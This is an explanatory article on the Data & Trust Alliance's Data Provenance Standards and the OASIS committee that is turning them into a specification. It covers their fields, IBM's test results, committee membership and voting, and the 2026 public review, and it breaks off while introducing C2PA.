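# The Data &amp; Trust Alliance's Data Provenance Standards and the OASIS committee turning them into a formal specification

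## The Data Provenance Standards that the Data & Trust Alliance published in 2024

The Data Provenance Standards are a common form for describing a dataset. A supplier fills in the form and sends it with the data, so the recipient can see who issued the dataset, how and when the data was collected, and what the law and the licence allow. The Data & Trust Alliance, a not-for-profit consortium of large US companies and institutions, published version 1.0.0 in July 2024, and the standards organisation OASIS Open took over the work in 2025.

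Ken Chenault, a former chief executive of American Express, and Sam Palmisano, a former chairman of IBM, founded the Alliance in 2020, according to Garrepy's *Data & Trust Alliance Releases v1.0.0 of Data Provenance Standards*. By the end of 2023 it had 26 members in 15 industries, with combined yearly revenues of more than $1.6 trillion, according to *Leading Corporations Introduce Data Provenance Standards* (2023), the Alliance's press release introducing the first draft. Its members included Walmart, Pfizer, UPS, Mastercard, Nike and IBM.

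The members wanted to know what they were getting when they bought data or when one department reused another's data. IBM's *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024), a case study of the company's own data reviews, describes the problem most concretely. Public information about a dataset's origin could be wrong or missing, so staff had to track down the details by hand. Even complete information sometimes needed a manual check because terms and definitions differed between datasets. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, also warns in *How IBM is gaining operational efficiency through enhanced data provenance transparency* (2024) that a third party can republish somebody else's data as its own.

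The Alliance cited two surveys to support its case. The software company Anaconda reported in 2022 that data scientists spent almost 40% of their time preparing and cleaning data. In a 2023 IBM survey, 61% of chief executives named unclear lineage and provenance as a top barrier to adopting generative AI. Neither figure measures the effect of missing provenance alone, since cleaning also includes fixing typing errors, gaps and duplicates, which a record of origin does not remove.

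A jar of blended honey can illustrate the terms metadata, provenance and lineage. The label is metadata, which is structured information about the honey, kept apart from the honey itself. Provenance is the record of where the honey came from and how it was produced, for instance that beekeepers in Kent took it from their hives in July and spun it out without heating. Lineage is the chain of earlier batches and treatments, such as honey from three farms being mixed in one tank, filtered and then bottled. People in the industry use "provenance" and "lineage" loosely. Lee Cox, an IBM vice president, counts lineage as part of provenance, whereas the Alliance gave lineage its own heading in its first draft.

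### The eight standards proposed in November 2023

The Alliance started from its members' complaints. The IAPP, a professional association for people who work in privacy, reported that the members identified their difficulties in 25 use cases and consolidated 53 standards into eight. Experts from nineteen member companies did the work, and Rob Thomas, a senior vice president at IBM, chaired the project. On 30 November 2023 the Alliance put out the eight as proposals and asked for comments. Nicastro (2023), in *AI Transparency*, printed a definition of each:

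- Source: the person, organisation, system or device from which the dataset came.
- Legal rights: the law that applies, any copyright, trademark or required attribution, and rules on where the data may be kept and processed.
- Privacy and protection: the kinds of sensitive data present, and any technique applied to protect them.
- Generation date: a timestamp for the creation of the dataset.
- Data type: what kind of data the set contains and how it is organised.
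- Generation method: how the data came about, for example through data mining or sensors.
- Intended use and restrictions: the purpose of the data, and the audiences who should not have access.
- Lineage: pointers to the metadata of the earlier datasets that make up the present one.

Each dataset would also carry a unique identifier for its provenance metadata, to help people track lineage over time.

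Much of this information already existed somewhere, but according to the Alliance, only the generation date appeared consistently in metadata. Five of the standards covered classifications that practitioners knew well but often omitted, such as labels for personal or health information. Without such a label, a company has to review and clear the same data again for each new use. The Alliance described only the intended-use standard and the unique identifier as entirely new.

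It also acknowledged that the standards are "less applicable to large language models trained with public, web-scale datasets". A web crawl collects pages from a vast number of owners, none of whom documents the data for the developer. The standards fit best where an identifiable supplier gives a defined dataset to an identifiable recipient, a situation the members knew from their own purchasing.

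### How version 1.0.0 regrouped them

Between the draft and the release, the Alliance collected comments and ran tests. Saira Jesani, its executive director, said in Help Net Security's *Cross-industry standards for data provenance in AI* (2024) that the whole project included more than 150 working sessions and that the testing involved more than 50 organisations. The most visible result was a cut from eight standards to three, named Source, Provenance and Use.

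Most of the old subject matter survives the cut as fields inside the three groups. David Kemp of the US National Security Agency showed the structure of the 1.0.0 schema as a tree in OASIS's *Naming for DP Model and Specification* (2025), a discussion among members of the committee that inherited the work. His tree leaves out plain entries, which Bobbit lists in *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*: the version of the standard, the dataset's title, a unique identifier, the location of the metadata, and the dates of creation and issue. The table below matches the 2023 proposals to these fields by name and definition.

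| Proposed in 2023 | Corresponding fields in version 1.0.0 |
|---|---|
| Source | Source: issuer, with address. Provenance: origin, with address; geography of origin |
| Legal rights | Use: licence; copyright; patent; trademark; places where processing is included or excluded; places where storage is allowed or forbidden |
| Privacy and protection | Use: confidentiality classification, with the regulation concerned; consents; privacy-enhancing tools, with category, parameters and result |
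| Generation date | Provenance: generation period |
| Data type | Provenance: format |
| Generation method | Provenance: generation method |
| Intended use and restrictions | Use: intended purpose |
| Lineage | No branch of that name; the unique identifier and the metadata location help to connect records |

Several of the changes go beyond regrouping. The old source standard became separate entries for the issuer and the origin, so a broker can no longer enter only its own name and omit the collector. The single timestamp became a period, which suits data that accumulate over weeks.

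The Alliance changed the privacy fields as IBM had asked. IBM objected to a question about whether the data were anonymised, because answering accurately requires knowledge of several legal definitions of anonymity. It proposed asking the supplier to name the tool used instead. A data engineer can answer that without a lawyer, and the recipient can then judge whether the tool was good enough. Garrepy says the revised metadata generally favours detail that "shows, not tells". The Alliance also gave more attention to consent language, the text people saw when a company collected their personal data.

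The 2023 draft had an entry for audiences who should not have access to a dataset. Kemp's tree has no branch for these audiences, and the exclusions it does include are for places.

It is less clear which fields are required and which are optional, because neither Kemp's tree nor Bobbit's list marks them. IBM's recommendation to make intended use mandatory implies that the version tested had both kinds of field and that suppliers could leave this one blank. Version 1.0.0 includes intended purpose, but Kemp's tree does not show whether the Alliance made it mandatory.

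The number of fields depends on how they are counted. Ricoledan's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which documents an unofficial open-source implementation, gives 22: eight under Source, six under Provenance and eight under Use. Kemp's tree has twelve branches under Use alone because it separates copyright from patent and trademark, and allowed places from forbidden ones. Ricoledan's *DTA Provenance Standards Demo* reports that the official schema file in JSON, a common text format for structured data, lacks a closing brace. The standard is meant to be machine-readable, but software cannot automatically check a record against this file until the brace is added, which is a trivial repair.

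### A worked record

Suppose that Larkfield Data, an invented broker, offers a software company 48,000 answers to a customer survey as training material for a customer-service chatbot. An invented supermarket chain, Penrow Foods, ran the survey. A record along the lines of version 1.0.0, with the field names in plain English, might look like this:

| Group | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Title and identifier | Grocery delivery survey 2024; PF-2024-017 |
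| Source | Issuer | Larkfield Data, Leeds |
| Provenance | Origin | Penrow Foods, York |
| Provenance | Geography of origin | United Kingdom |
| Provenance | Generation period | 4 March to 26 April 2024 |
| Provenance | Generation method | Online questionnaire, sent by e-mail to loyalty-card holders |
| Provenance | Format | CSV |
| Use | Classification | Personal data, under the UK's data protection law |
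| Use | Consents | Link to the notice that respondents saw: Penrow will use the answers to improve its delivery service |
| Use | Privacy-enhancing tool | Pseudonymisation: codes in place of names and e-mail addresses |
| Use | Processing and storage | Allowed in the UK and the EU, forbidden elsewhere |
| Use | Licence | Three years, no resale |
| Use | Copyright, patent, trademark | Copyright Penrow Foods; no patent; no trademark |
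| Use | Intended purpose | Fine-tuning of customer-service models |

The buyer can see that Larkfield did not collect the data, and knows whom to ask whether the broker has the right to sell them. A company whose only servers are in Virginia can rule out the dataset from the line on storage. Most usefully, two fields read together show that the respondents agreed to help improve a delivery service, while Larkfield is offering their answers to train a chatbot. A lawyer would need to judge whether the consent covers that use, but the buyer can now ask before paying.

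Jesani argues that knowing where data came from and how it was collected helps companies spot possible bias. Here, the record shows that the respondents were loyalty-card holders who answered e-mails, and they may differ from Penrow's other customers. The buyer cannot measure any resulting bias, because the record contains no response rate and no breakdown by age or region. The buyer also cannot tell how many answers are careless or duplicated, or how easily somebody could identify the respondents from what they wrote.

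One record covers the whole dataset, so if a respondent later withdraws consent, the buyer cannot use the metadata to find that person's row. And if Larkfield had merged Penrow's survey with two others, a single record would not show that the data came from three surveys. Michael Meehan, general counsel of the AI company Howso, an Alliance member, told the IAPP that brokers who combine data should supply multiple labels, reaching all the way upstream. Brokers can do this only if the upstream companies wrote labels.

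The buyer also has to trust the entries Larkfield wrote, because Kemp's tree has no branch for a signature or an auditor's finding. A false entry in the right format looks the same as a true one. The buyer's protection is the contract, which can make the broker liable for false entries.

### IBM's test

IBM carried out the only test of the standards with published figures. It was also one of the nineteen companies that wrote the standards, and one of its executives chaired the project. IBM calls itself a co-creator in its own case study.

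IBM's test measured data quality and the time staff took to submit and review requests for data clearance, the internal approval a dataset needs before IBM's developers may use it. IBM first compared the standards with its own intake requirements for data that go into foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other applications build. It asked whether the standards' fields held enough information to judge a dataset's suitability for pre-training, for fine-tuning and alignment, for evaluation, and for producing synthetic data.

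Developers and researchers with varying experience then filled in the metadata for several kinds of dataset, including IBM's own data, commercially licensed data, and sets containing hate speech or profanity. Specialists in AI ethics checked the entries for completeness and accuracy and discussed the difficulties with the developers and researchers. These difficulties came mostly from the wording and layout of the standards and their guidance, and seldom from a lack of expertise. This part of the test is the most informative for a prospective user because it led to specific requests for change, including the request about privacy tools.

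The well-known figures come from Montgomery, who reported in November 2024 that average clearance time had fallen by 58% for third-party data and by 62% for data that IBM owned. The fall took place over eight months in which IBM "tested the Data Provenance Standards and implemented other technology and process enhancements". Neither Montgomery nor the June case study gives the number of requests or the average time at the start or end, so a fall of 58% could mean from ten weeks to about four weeks, or from ten hours to about four hours.

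The larger difficulty is telling how much the standards contributed to the drop. IBM changed its tools and procedures in the same months, and it had no comparison group of requests that went through the new process without the new metadata. The mix of requests may also have shifted. By August 2024 IBM had received more requests in both categories than in all of 2023, and if the additional ones were simpler, that alone would have lowered the average. IBM acknowledges the other changes in its case study and calls the standards "a meaningful contributing factor", which is a fair reading of the evidence but leaves the size of the contribution unknown. On quality, IBM offered only initial observations that pointed to an improvement.

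OASIS's *Technical Committee Charter*, the founding document of the committee that took over the standards, lists both percentages as results of testing the data provenance standards, without mentioning that the other enhancements contributed. Readers who see the figures there will credit the metadata with the entire saving.

### Other documented use

IBM adopted the standards only in part. Montgomery writes that the company implemented "key elements" of them in the programme that governs its data and models, and aligned its internal rules with them "where appropriate". She says the fields for method, confidentiality classification and issuer in particular sped up reviews. The method field helps because aggregators often leave out how they compiled their data, and the issuer field gives a reviewer somebody to contact.

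There is much less evidence from other companies. Dun & Bradstreet, which sells business data, agreed in 2023 to help test the draft. Jesani counts more than 50 testing organisations but does not give their results, and Garrepy mentions a number of case studies but describes only IBM's. Testing a draft is also a smaller commitment than requiring the metadata from every supplier, which would give data sellers a reason to produce it.

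To make the standards easier to try, the Alliance released a free metadata generator, a web page where a supplier enters the metadata and receives it as a JSON, XML, YAML or CSV file. Jesani recommended that companies begin with a trial involving one data provider and include legal and compliance staff as well as developers.

According to the charter, the AI Alliance, an association that promotes open AI development, adopted the standards for its definition of data trust. The charter also mentions an integration with the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Ricoledan's implementation attaches the metadata to files in Git, the version-control system that most programmers use, and includes sample records for chest X-rays, sensor readings and financial transactions. Ricoledan presents it as an educational project. Its field names differ from those in Kemp's tree, so records made with one would have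 to be translated for software built for the other.

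## The move to OASIS and the organisations that take part

The Alliance expected to revise version 1.0.0. Kristina Podnar, its senior policy director, called the text "about 80% there" in an interview published in March 2025 by the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive. By then the Alliance had arranged for OASIS Open to take over the revision. OASIS is a non-profit organisation whose members write technical standards together in areas such as cybersecurity, digital identity and emergency management. In its press release on the new committee, OASIS (2025) says that official standards bodies ratify many of its standards and that governments refer to them in procurement.

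The transfer first appears in the public record on 27 January 2025, when Kelly Cullinane, OASIS's director for standards development, invited members to comment on a draft charter (*Call for Comment*, 2025). OASIS announced the committee on 6 March, and it first met on 8 April. The Alliance may have decided on the move in 2024, since the draft charter would have taken time to write, but neither the charter nor the press release dates the decision, and there is no other evidence for that year. Cullinane's notice gives deadlines in February 2024, but these must be errors for February 2025, because she posted it in January 2025.

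### What the Alliance gained and gave up

Technical committees write OASIS standards. A committee needs at least five people to start, two of whom must represent member organisations. Anyone whose employer belongs to OASIS can join, as can individual members. Everyone else can read the committee's e-mails and send comments.

The committee has to work in public. OASIS (2024) requires members of all its committees to conduct official business only on systems it designates, and anyone can read the committees' documents, e-mails and ballot results. Members cannot vote by proxy, and a ballot held outside a meeting must stay open for at least seven days. If a data buyer wonders why the standard lacks a certain field, they can look up the discussion and see who voted for the text.

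The Alliance also hoped to reach the companies that could build the metadata into their products. Podnar said the sponsors, all technology companies, "want tools in the marketplace".

In exchange, the Alliance gave up control of the text. Sparrell (2025) explained in *Contributions*, a discussion among the members two days after their first meeting, that a contributor alone decides what to submit and the group then decides how much of it becomes agreed text. OASIS's *Document Life Cycle Best Practices* (2024) confirms that a committee must consider every contribution but need not adopt any of it. The Alliance planned to contribute its technical specification, an executive briefing, a set of use cases and possibly its metadata generator. The charter gives the Alliance no reserved seat and no veto over changes to its contributions.

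In the same discussion, Podnar proposed a public repository for the specification's source files. Fotis Psallidas of Microsoft voted in favour, but suggested keeping tools and sample software in a separate repository, so that companies could adopt the standard without feeling tied to somebody else's software. The Alliance's metadata generator is one such tool.

### The patent rule

Patents can make a free standard expensive to use. If following the standard requires a patented way of attaching tags to data, the company that owns the patent could wait until thousands of firms have adopted the standard and then demand a fee from each of them.

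The charter guards against this with a "non-assertion" rule. OASIS's *Intellectual Property Rights (IPR) Policy FAQ* describes it as an agreement by all parties not to enforce any patent or other intellectual property right they may have. A firm that implements the standard therefore needs no licence from them, so it pays no fee and negotiates no terms. OASIS lets each committee choose among four patent rules, and this one is the most generous to users. Under the least generous, patent holders must offer everybody a licence on reasonable terms but may charge for it.

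After a 60-day grace period, the rule binds people and companies that take part in the committee. It also binds any OASIS member that contributes technical work, if that work ends up in an approved specification. A company that neither takes part nor contributes keeps all its rights, so the patent holder in the example could still sue if it had never joined. OASIS acknowledges that no standards organisation can rule out such claims.

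The promise covers only patents that a firm would necessarily infringe by implementing an approved Committee Specification or OASIS Standard. Until the committee approves one, its participants can test drafts under a separate prototyping licence. The promise also applies only to the metadata format, so a buyer who receives a dataset with a record that follows the standard still needs the right to use the data.

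The committee cannot change the rule later, so companies can rely on it when they decide whether to join. Members who wanted a different rule would have to close the committee and start a new one.

### The charter's purpose and scope

OASIS's *Call for Participation* (2025) prints the committee's charter in full. The stated aim is to turn the Alliance's standards into "a universal data governance norm". The most practical change is that the committee is to develop tags for databases, tables and columns, whereas a version 1.0.0 record describes a dataset as a whole. In the invented Penrow Foods survey, the supplier could then record that customers typed the comments in one column and a courier firm supplied the delivery times in another. The charter does not mention tags for single rows, so the problem of respondents who withdraw consent would remain.

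The scope also includes data outside ordinary tables, such as data in graph databases, which store items and the links between them, and NoSQL databases, which do not need a fixed table layout. It also includes data that programs exchange through interfaces called APIs.

The charter treats location in more detail than version 1.0.0, which has a field for the geography of origin. Location metadata may include latitude and longitude, political boundaries, the organisation involved and, where relevant, attributes of a person. This metadata is meant to help recipients decide how far to trust data based on their origin. Precise coordinates can also reveal who supplied the data, so suppliers would sometimes have to choose between detail and privacy.

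The committee will not develop tags for misinformation, disinformation or malinformation (usually, true information spread to cause harm). Users have to make those judgements themselves. A record could show, for example, that an article came from a particular newspaper on a particular day, but not whether it is true. This limit is sensible because a supplier can document where it got an article but often could not check its contents, and buyers would have little reason to accept its verdict.

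The committee also has to define provenance, lineage and pedigree, which the charter describes as distinct but connected without explaining how they differ. It must give guidance on software that creates and checks metadata automatically, since few suppliers would tag thousands of columns by hand. The charter leaves highly specialised requirements to industry groups.

### Founders and chairs

OASIS named five founding sponsors: Cisco, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat, a software company that IBM owns. Fourteen people signed the proposal for the committee. Most worked for the sponsors, and two, Podnar and Saira Jesani, worked for the Alliance. The others were Duncan Sparrell of the consultancy sFractal, Janaye Minter of the US National Security Agency, and Stefan Hagen, who joined as an individual. The agency also gave formal support as an OASIS member, but the charter does not explain why.

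The proposers came from a different part of the economy than the companies that wrote version 1.0.0. Of the seven such companies that Cybersecurity Dive names, including American Express and Humana, only IBM had an employee among the proposers. The charter nevertheless lists finance, healthcare and retail in particular as expected sources of participants. At the outset, the Alliance's own staff came closest to representing those industries.

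The Alliance had a strong hand in the start of the committee. Podnar was its convener, the person who organises a committee before it has chairs. When Cullinane (2025), in *Inviting nominations for Chair of the DPS TC*, asked for candidates, Podnar put forward three on the Alliance's behalf, and all three became chairs:

- Bryan Bortnick, a lawyer for data governance at IBM, who had helped to create version 1.0.0.
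- Lisa Bobbitt, a privacy engineer at Cisco.
- Fotis Psallidas of Microsoft, a specialist in data management.

### Who could vote in April 2026

In April 2025 the committee had 18 voting members. A year later it had eight. Bobbitt (2026) listed them by name in *OASIS DPS TC approval needed for Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0*, when she asked them to approve the draft specification. Her list does not give their employers, but six of the eight can be matched to an employer from their replies, and Psallidas from his post as chair. The table compares them with the proposers of 2025.

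| Organisation | Proposers, March 2025 | Voting members, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 1 | 3 (Lisa Bobbitt, Cheryl Radix, Jamie Yu) |
| Blue Street Data | 0 | 2 (Andy Hannah, Wyatt Schroth) |
| IBM | 1 | 1 (Bryan Bortnick) |
| Microsoft | 3 | 1 (Fotis Psallidas) |
| Intel | 3 | None identified |
| Red Hat | 1 | None identified |
| Data & Trust Alliance | 2 | None identified |
| National Security Agency | 1 | None identified |
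| sFractal and one individual member | 2 | None identified |
| Employer unknown | 0 | 1 (Kate Gallo) |

Kate Gallo did not reply in the discussion and her employer is unknown, so it is impossible to say exactly which founders lacked a vote. But as one person, she can have represented at most one of Intel, Red Hat, the Alliance and the National Security Agency in the vote, so at least one of the five founding sponsors had none.

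Blue Street Data, a data company, was neither a sponsor nor a proposer, but its chief executive, Andy Hannah, was already taking part two days after the first meeting. A year later, only Cisco had more votes. OASIS gives each regular participant a vote, so a company that sends three gets three votes. Bobbitt's motion needed five votes to pass, and Cisco and Blue Street Data had five between them. Any member company can get as many votes by sending more people, but while few do, two companies can decide what goes into a draft.

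### Why a missing name does not prove withdrawal

Voting rights at OASIS depend on attendance. To vote at the first meeting, people only had to join the committee a week in advance and attend, which helps to explain the high figure of 18. After that, in committees that meet often, members lose the vote if they miss two meetings in a row without a leave of absence, according to OASIS's *Losing Voting Rights in a TC*. They normally regain it by attending two in a row, as OASIS's *Gain voting rights* explains. In December 2025 the committee scheduled meetings two weeks apart, so a member could have lost the vote by taking a three-week holiday.

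The rule lets a committee keep working when members stop attending. The committee can make decisions at a meeting only if enough voting members are present, and that number would be harder to reach if absentees kept their votes.

Members can also choose to give up their vote. OASIS's *Become a Persistent Non-Voting Member* describes how a member can do this with a single e-mail and still attend meetings, contribute text and write to the mailing list. This suits an engineer who wants to work on the schema and has little interest in ballots.

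Several people missing from the April 2026 list had worked on the draft months before. OASIS's *DPS TC Meeting is starting now* (2026) shows that Hagen and Bryan Kyle of IBM were giving feedback in January. David Kemp of the National Security Agency was due to review the updated schema, according to the minutes OASIS (2025) posted for 2 December. Roman Zhukov of Red Hat attended that December meeting as a voting member. He may have missed two meetings since, given up his vote or left the committee, but the list doesn't show which.

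The evidence of continued involvement is weakest for Intel. It supplied three of the 14 proposers, as many as Microsoft, but none of its three was on the voting list, and the December minutes record nobody from the company as present. Intel may have taken part in other meetings.

### The Alliance after Podnar's departure

Podnar was also the committee's secretary. On 26 August 2025 she sent out her last minutes with a farewell. Podnar (2025), in *Draft meeting minutes for adoption (August 26, 2025)*, wrote that she would be "cheering you on from the sidelines" and looked forward to adopting the standards in future work. She did not say why she was leaving or whether she was also leaving the Alliance. The chairs put the search for a new secretary on the agenda for 9 September, and by December Jamie Yu of Cisco had taken the job.

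The Alliance continued to supply the committee with material. In December the committee was waiting for it to formally submit a use case study, and Bortnick suggested presenting the study's findings to the members. Bobbitt was revising the schema at the time, drawing on the Alliance's original version and checking that the new one agreed with it. She was also adding ways to describe sensitive data about customers and organisations, because the existing fields mainly covered information that identifies individuals.

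## The draft specification and its path to approval

The committee missed its target of finishing by late 2025 and released Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 for public comment in May 2026. The draft includes the schema that Lisa Bobbitt was revising in December 2025. As of 30 May 2026, the latest date in the available record, the review was still open and the draft needed two more approvals to become an OASIS Standard.

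### How OASIS approves a specification

A specification starts as a working draft, which its editors can change without a vote. Once the committee considers the draft mature enough, it approves the text as a Committee Specification Draft and sends it out for public review. After the review, the committee can approve the text as a Committee Specification. This stage brings many of the benefits, including the patent promise, and a committee may stop there. To become an OASIS Standard, the text also needs the consent of OASIS's wider membership.

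OASIS's *The Document Life Cycle for TCs* (2023) lists the vote needed for each stage up to Committee Specification, and OASIS (2020) defines the majorities in a glossary that took effect in December 2020. The last column of the table applies these definitions to the eight people who could vote in April 2026.

| Step | Vote needed | With eight voting members |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt a working draft as a committee project | More yes votes than no votes | Depends on how many vote |
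| Approve a Committee Specification Draft | Yes from more than half of all voting members | 5 yes |
| Open a public review | Yes from more than half of all voting members | 5 yes |
| Approve a Committee Specification | Yes from at least two thirds of all voting members, and no from at most a quarter | 6 yes |
| Become an OASIS Standard | Consent of OASIS's member organisations | Not a committee vote |

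In the second through fourth rows, the threshold depends on how many people can vote, whether or not they do. A member who doesn't vote therefore makes it as hard to reach five or six yes votes as a member who votes no.

OASIS's *Technical Committee (TC) Process* (2017) requires the first review to last at least 30 days. It also requires the committee to acknowledge and track each comment and publish what it decided. OASIS amended this document in 2020, but its notice to members about the amendments (OASIS, 2020) mentions no change to the length of reviews.

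If the committee then makes a "material" change, it must hold another review of at least 15 days, limited to the changes. A change is material if it widens the specification's scope or would force someone to modify software that already complies. For example, correcting a spelling mistake would not be material, but making a dataset's intended purpose a mandatory field would be, because programs that leave it out would need an update.

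Under the 2017 rules, before the Committee Specification can become an OASIS Standard, three parties must also state in writing that they have used it successfully, and at least one of them must be an OASIS member organisation. IBM's published test cannot count, because IBM tested the Alliance's standards and not the committee's text. A public review of at least 60 days follows. Member organisations then have at least 14 days to object, and those that do not respond are treated as consenting. Fifteen valid objections defeat the proposal. If there are one to 14, the committee has 30 days to resolve them or withdraw the proposal.

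### From the Alliance's files to a data model

The Alliance handed over its technical material in several pieces. On 14 April 2025, six days after the committee's first meeting, Kristina Podnar uploaded the JSON schema with example records (*Metadata schema and examples for JSON encoding uploaded*, 2025). The same evening she contributed a code library for programs that exchange such records, which she describes in *Metadata Reference Library (Javascript/TypeScript)* (2025).

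A spreadsheet followed on 3 June, containing the standards and sample values for some of the fields, so members could study them without reading code. Podnar (2025), in *PR #31 Contribution of Excel spreadsheet with DPS and values (prototype)*, calls it an early prototype. The file name is dated 24 April 2024, several weeks before the Alliance published version 1.0.0, so the spreadsheet may not match the published fields exactly.

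On 6 May 2025, the members assigned editors and discussed a baseline for the schema (Podnar, 2025, *Meeting Minutes for May 6, 2025*). On 17 June, they went through the metadata using the spreadsheet and a presentation (Podnar, 2025, *June 17 TC meeting notes and supporting materials*). By then a working draft existed, but David Kemp described the content of its tables as "just a strawman" that the committee would replace. He wanted the members to agree first on the form of the specification.

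In OASIS's discussion of naming, Kemp proposed giving every group of fields a named type. A version 1.0.0 record has one place for the issuer's address and another for the address of the data's origin. With named types, the specification can define "Address" once and refer to it in both places. The committee would then need to change only one definition to add a country code later.

Named types also make it possible to write records in XML, an older text format that many business systems still use. Unlike a JSON record, an XML record has to open with a named tag, such as "DataProvenance", and the Alliance's schema had no name for the record as a whole. Kemp's larger aim was a single information model from which software could produce matching schemas for JSON, XML and compact binary data. The committee would then not have to maintain several schemas by hand, which could become inconsistent.

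Podnar supported the proposal. Stefan Hagen saw no need to rush and preferred to work out first which questions the metadata should answer, such as which dataset a record belongs to, when it last changed, whether it is the latest version, and which region's rules apply. He also suggested a pointer to further verifiable claims about the data. This could lead to an auditor's signed report, for instance, so the buyer would not have to rely on the supplier's word alone. Podnar put the naming question forward for the meeting on 1 July, but the outcome is unclear, as is whether Hagen's pointer was adopted.

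The committee had trouble agreeing on a title. In Podnar's *Call for agenda input for June 3 DPS TC meeting, follow-up reminders* (2025), Duncan Sparrell asked the members to choose one before they promoted the work. Hagen disliked "Data Provenance Metadata" and proposed "Data Provenance Descriptor", because he wanted data to be self-describing instead of having labels stored separately. In June the members chose "Data Provenance", but the published draft is titled "Data Provenance Metadata".

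### The revision of December 2025 and January 2026

OASIS's December minutes report Bobbitt's additions on customers and organisations, which would help with data such as a wholesaler's order history. The file may show how much each restaurant buys and at what discount. The restaurants would want to keep this confidential even if the file names no individuals, and a buyer of the file who checks only for personal data could miss that.

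The committee named Kemp, Hagen, Bryan Bortnick and Fotis Psallidas to review the schema. On 8 January 2026 Bobbitt sent the revised text to all members and asked for comments by the following Tuesday. Hagen responded in time, and Bryan Kyle added comments on 20 January. Both posted the details of their comments on GitHub, where the committee keeps its files, so the e-mails show who reviewed the text but not what they wanted to change. The committee later voted on an updated version of the same file.

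Hagen also asked for comments on a technical report he had submitted in September. Technical reports give background and impose no requirements. A month earlier, the December minutes had already included a request for everyone to read it. Five members attended the December meeting, so the committee probably had too few people to review everything it had started.

### A timetable that slipped by most of a year

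The charter called for initial drafts by mid-2025, then public feedback, and publication of the finished standards by late 2025. On 1 July 2025, Podnar still hoped to release the text for comment within about six weeks. The public review opened on 13 May 2026, nine months later than she had hoped.

The committee had a working draft by May 2025, but that probably didn't meet the first deadline. The draft contained placeholder content, which made it of little use to outsiders, and the drafts described in the charter were clearly meant to be ready for public feedback.

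The charter planned one meeting a month, and in May and June 2025 the members met every two weeks, so infrequent meetings do not explain the delay. Members spent some of their effort on supporting material. At the end of May, ten proposed changes to the committee's list of frequently asked questions were up for a vote, and members were also writing an executive briefing. Podnar's departure in August and the loss of active members probably delayed the work more. In these discussions, no member gives a reason for the delay, so how much each factor contributed is a guess.

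Under the 2017 rules, OASIS's administrator may close a committee that fails to complete its deliverables on the schedule in its charter. The provenance committee will probably stay open, because its charter allows the dates to move and OASIS staff were promoting the draft in May 2026.

### The ballot

Bobbitt opened the ballot on 30 April 2026 with a motion to approve the text as a Committee Specification Draft and submit it for 30 days of public review. Voting was open until the end of 7 May, the date on the published draft. The motion needed five yes votes and received six, all within about 15 hours. Nobody voted no, and none of the six commented on the text. Psallidas and Kate Gallo did not post a vote in Bobbitt's thread.

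Six yes votes is also the minimum the committee would need to approve a Committee Specification if the same eight people could vote. If one of the six then abstained, the motion would fail unless Psallidas or Gallo voted yes. If one of the six instead lost the right to vote, the other five would still meet the threshold, which falls to five with seven voting members.

The published draft names Kemp and Hagen as its editors. Neither had a vote on it.

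### What is known about the draft

The committee's messages give the draft's purpose, editors and file formats, but they do not list its fields or specify which are required, which values a supplier may enter or what a record must contain to comply. A complete comparison with version 1.0.0 would require the draft's text and schema files. The messages clearly document only one change in subject matter, the extension to data about customers and organisations, but they describe Bobbitt's plan for it and not the final wording.

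OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) describes the draft as a schema for tracking the "origin, movement, integrity, and quality of data". The schema is meant to work with any software and in any jurisdiction, and to automate some checks that people now make by hand. The mention of quality is surprising because a version 1.0.0 record contains no direct measure of it, such as the share of missing or duplicate entries, and the members did not discuss adding one in the messages described here. Readers may want to check the schema for such fields before relying on that description.

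The invitation also credits the draft to "over 150 deep dives" across industries. Saira Jesani gave almost the same figure in 2024, so the deep dives were most likely part of the Alliance's work on version 1.0.0, before the committee existed.

It is uncertain whether the draft includes the tags for single tables and columns that the charter promised. Bobbitt's motion repeated the charter's sentence about consistent tagging almost word for word, but left out "down to database, table, and column levels". She may only have wanted to shorten it, but buyers cannot be sure that the draft can record where a single column came from.

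The charter also lists titles for three planned specifications: one on provenance metadata, one on data lineage for AI compliance, and one on transparency and accountability. The draft corresponds to the first. The committee may have left some of the lineage work for the second, although its members do not discuss such a plan.

OASIS's 2017 process requires any specification that goes to public review to include a numbered list of conformance clauses, the conditions a product must meet before its maker can claim to follow the specification. A supplier could use such a list to check whether a record without an intended purpose still complies, which is unclear for version 1.0.0.

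The rules also require schemas to be valid and to come in separate text files. The Alliance's schema file would fail the validity requirement because it is missing a brace. If a schema file and the written specification disagree, the schema file takes precedence, so a mistake in it would matter more than one in the explanatory text. OASIS published the draft's schemas in their own folder, alongside the specification in three formats.

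### The public review

The review ran from 13 May to 12 June 2026, and anyone could comment. Cullinane (2026), in *Promoting DPS Public Review*, told the committee that OASIS had e-mailed all its members and its contacts at the Alliance, published a blog post and posted notices on LinkedIn. She also reported a fault in the committee's mailing list for comments. A second address in the invitation was working, but anyone who wrote only to the mailing list may have had trouble getting through.

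Thomas Schmidt sent comments on 23 May. A week later, Hagen (2026) confirmed receiving them in *Receipt of dps-prov-meta-0-1-csdpr-01 feedback from Thomas Schmidt* and apologised for the time it had taken to sort out the comment channels. He copied Schmidt's whole message into one GitHub ticket and split it into several smaller ones so that the committee could deal with each point separately. Hagen does not summarise the comments or say whom Schmidt works for. He promised that the committee would report its decisions in the tickets after the review ended.

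It is unclear how the committee resolved Schmidt's points, who else commented, or whether the draft has moved to a later stage. Because the committee had received comments, the 2017 rules barred it from voting on a Committee Specification before 19 June 2026, a week after the review closed. If the members made a material change in response to a comment, they would also have had to approve a new draft and hold a second review before that vote.

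## How the work relates to C2PA, the Data Provenance Initiative and other standards

Several other groups also document where data comes from. They differ in what they describe, who writes the record and whether the recipient can check it, and these differences explain why a supplier might fill in the committee's form as well. Some have worked with the Data & Trust Alliance, while others only do similar work.

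### How C2PA signs a media file

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for attaching a signed history to a media file. A newsroom that receives a photograph can use the history to see what kind of camera took it and whether anyone has altered the file since. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, uses a camera as its main example:

1. The camera writes statements about the photograph, called assertions, such as the make of the camera and a thumbnail of the image.
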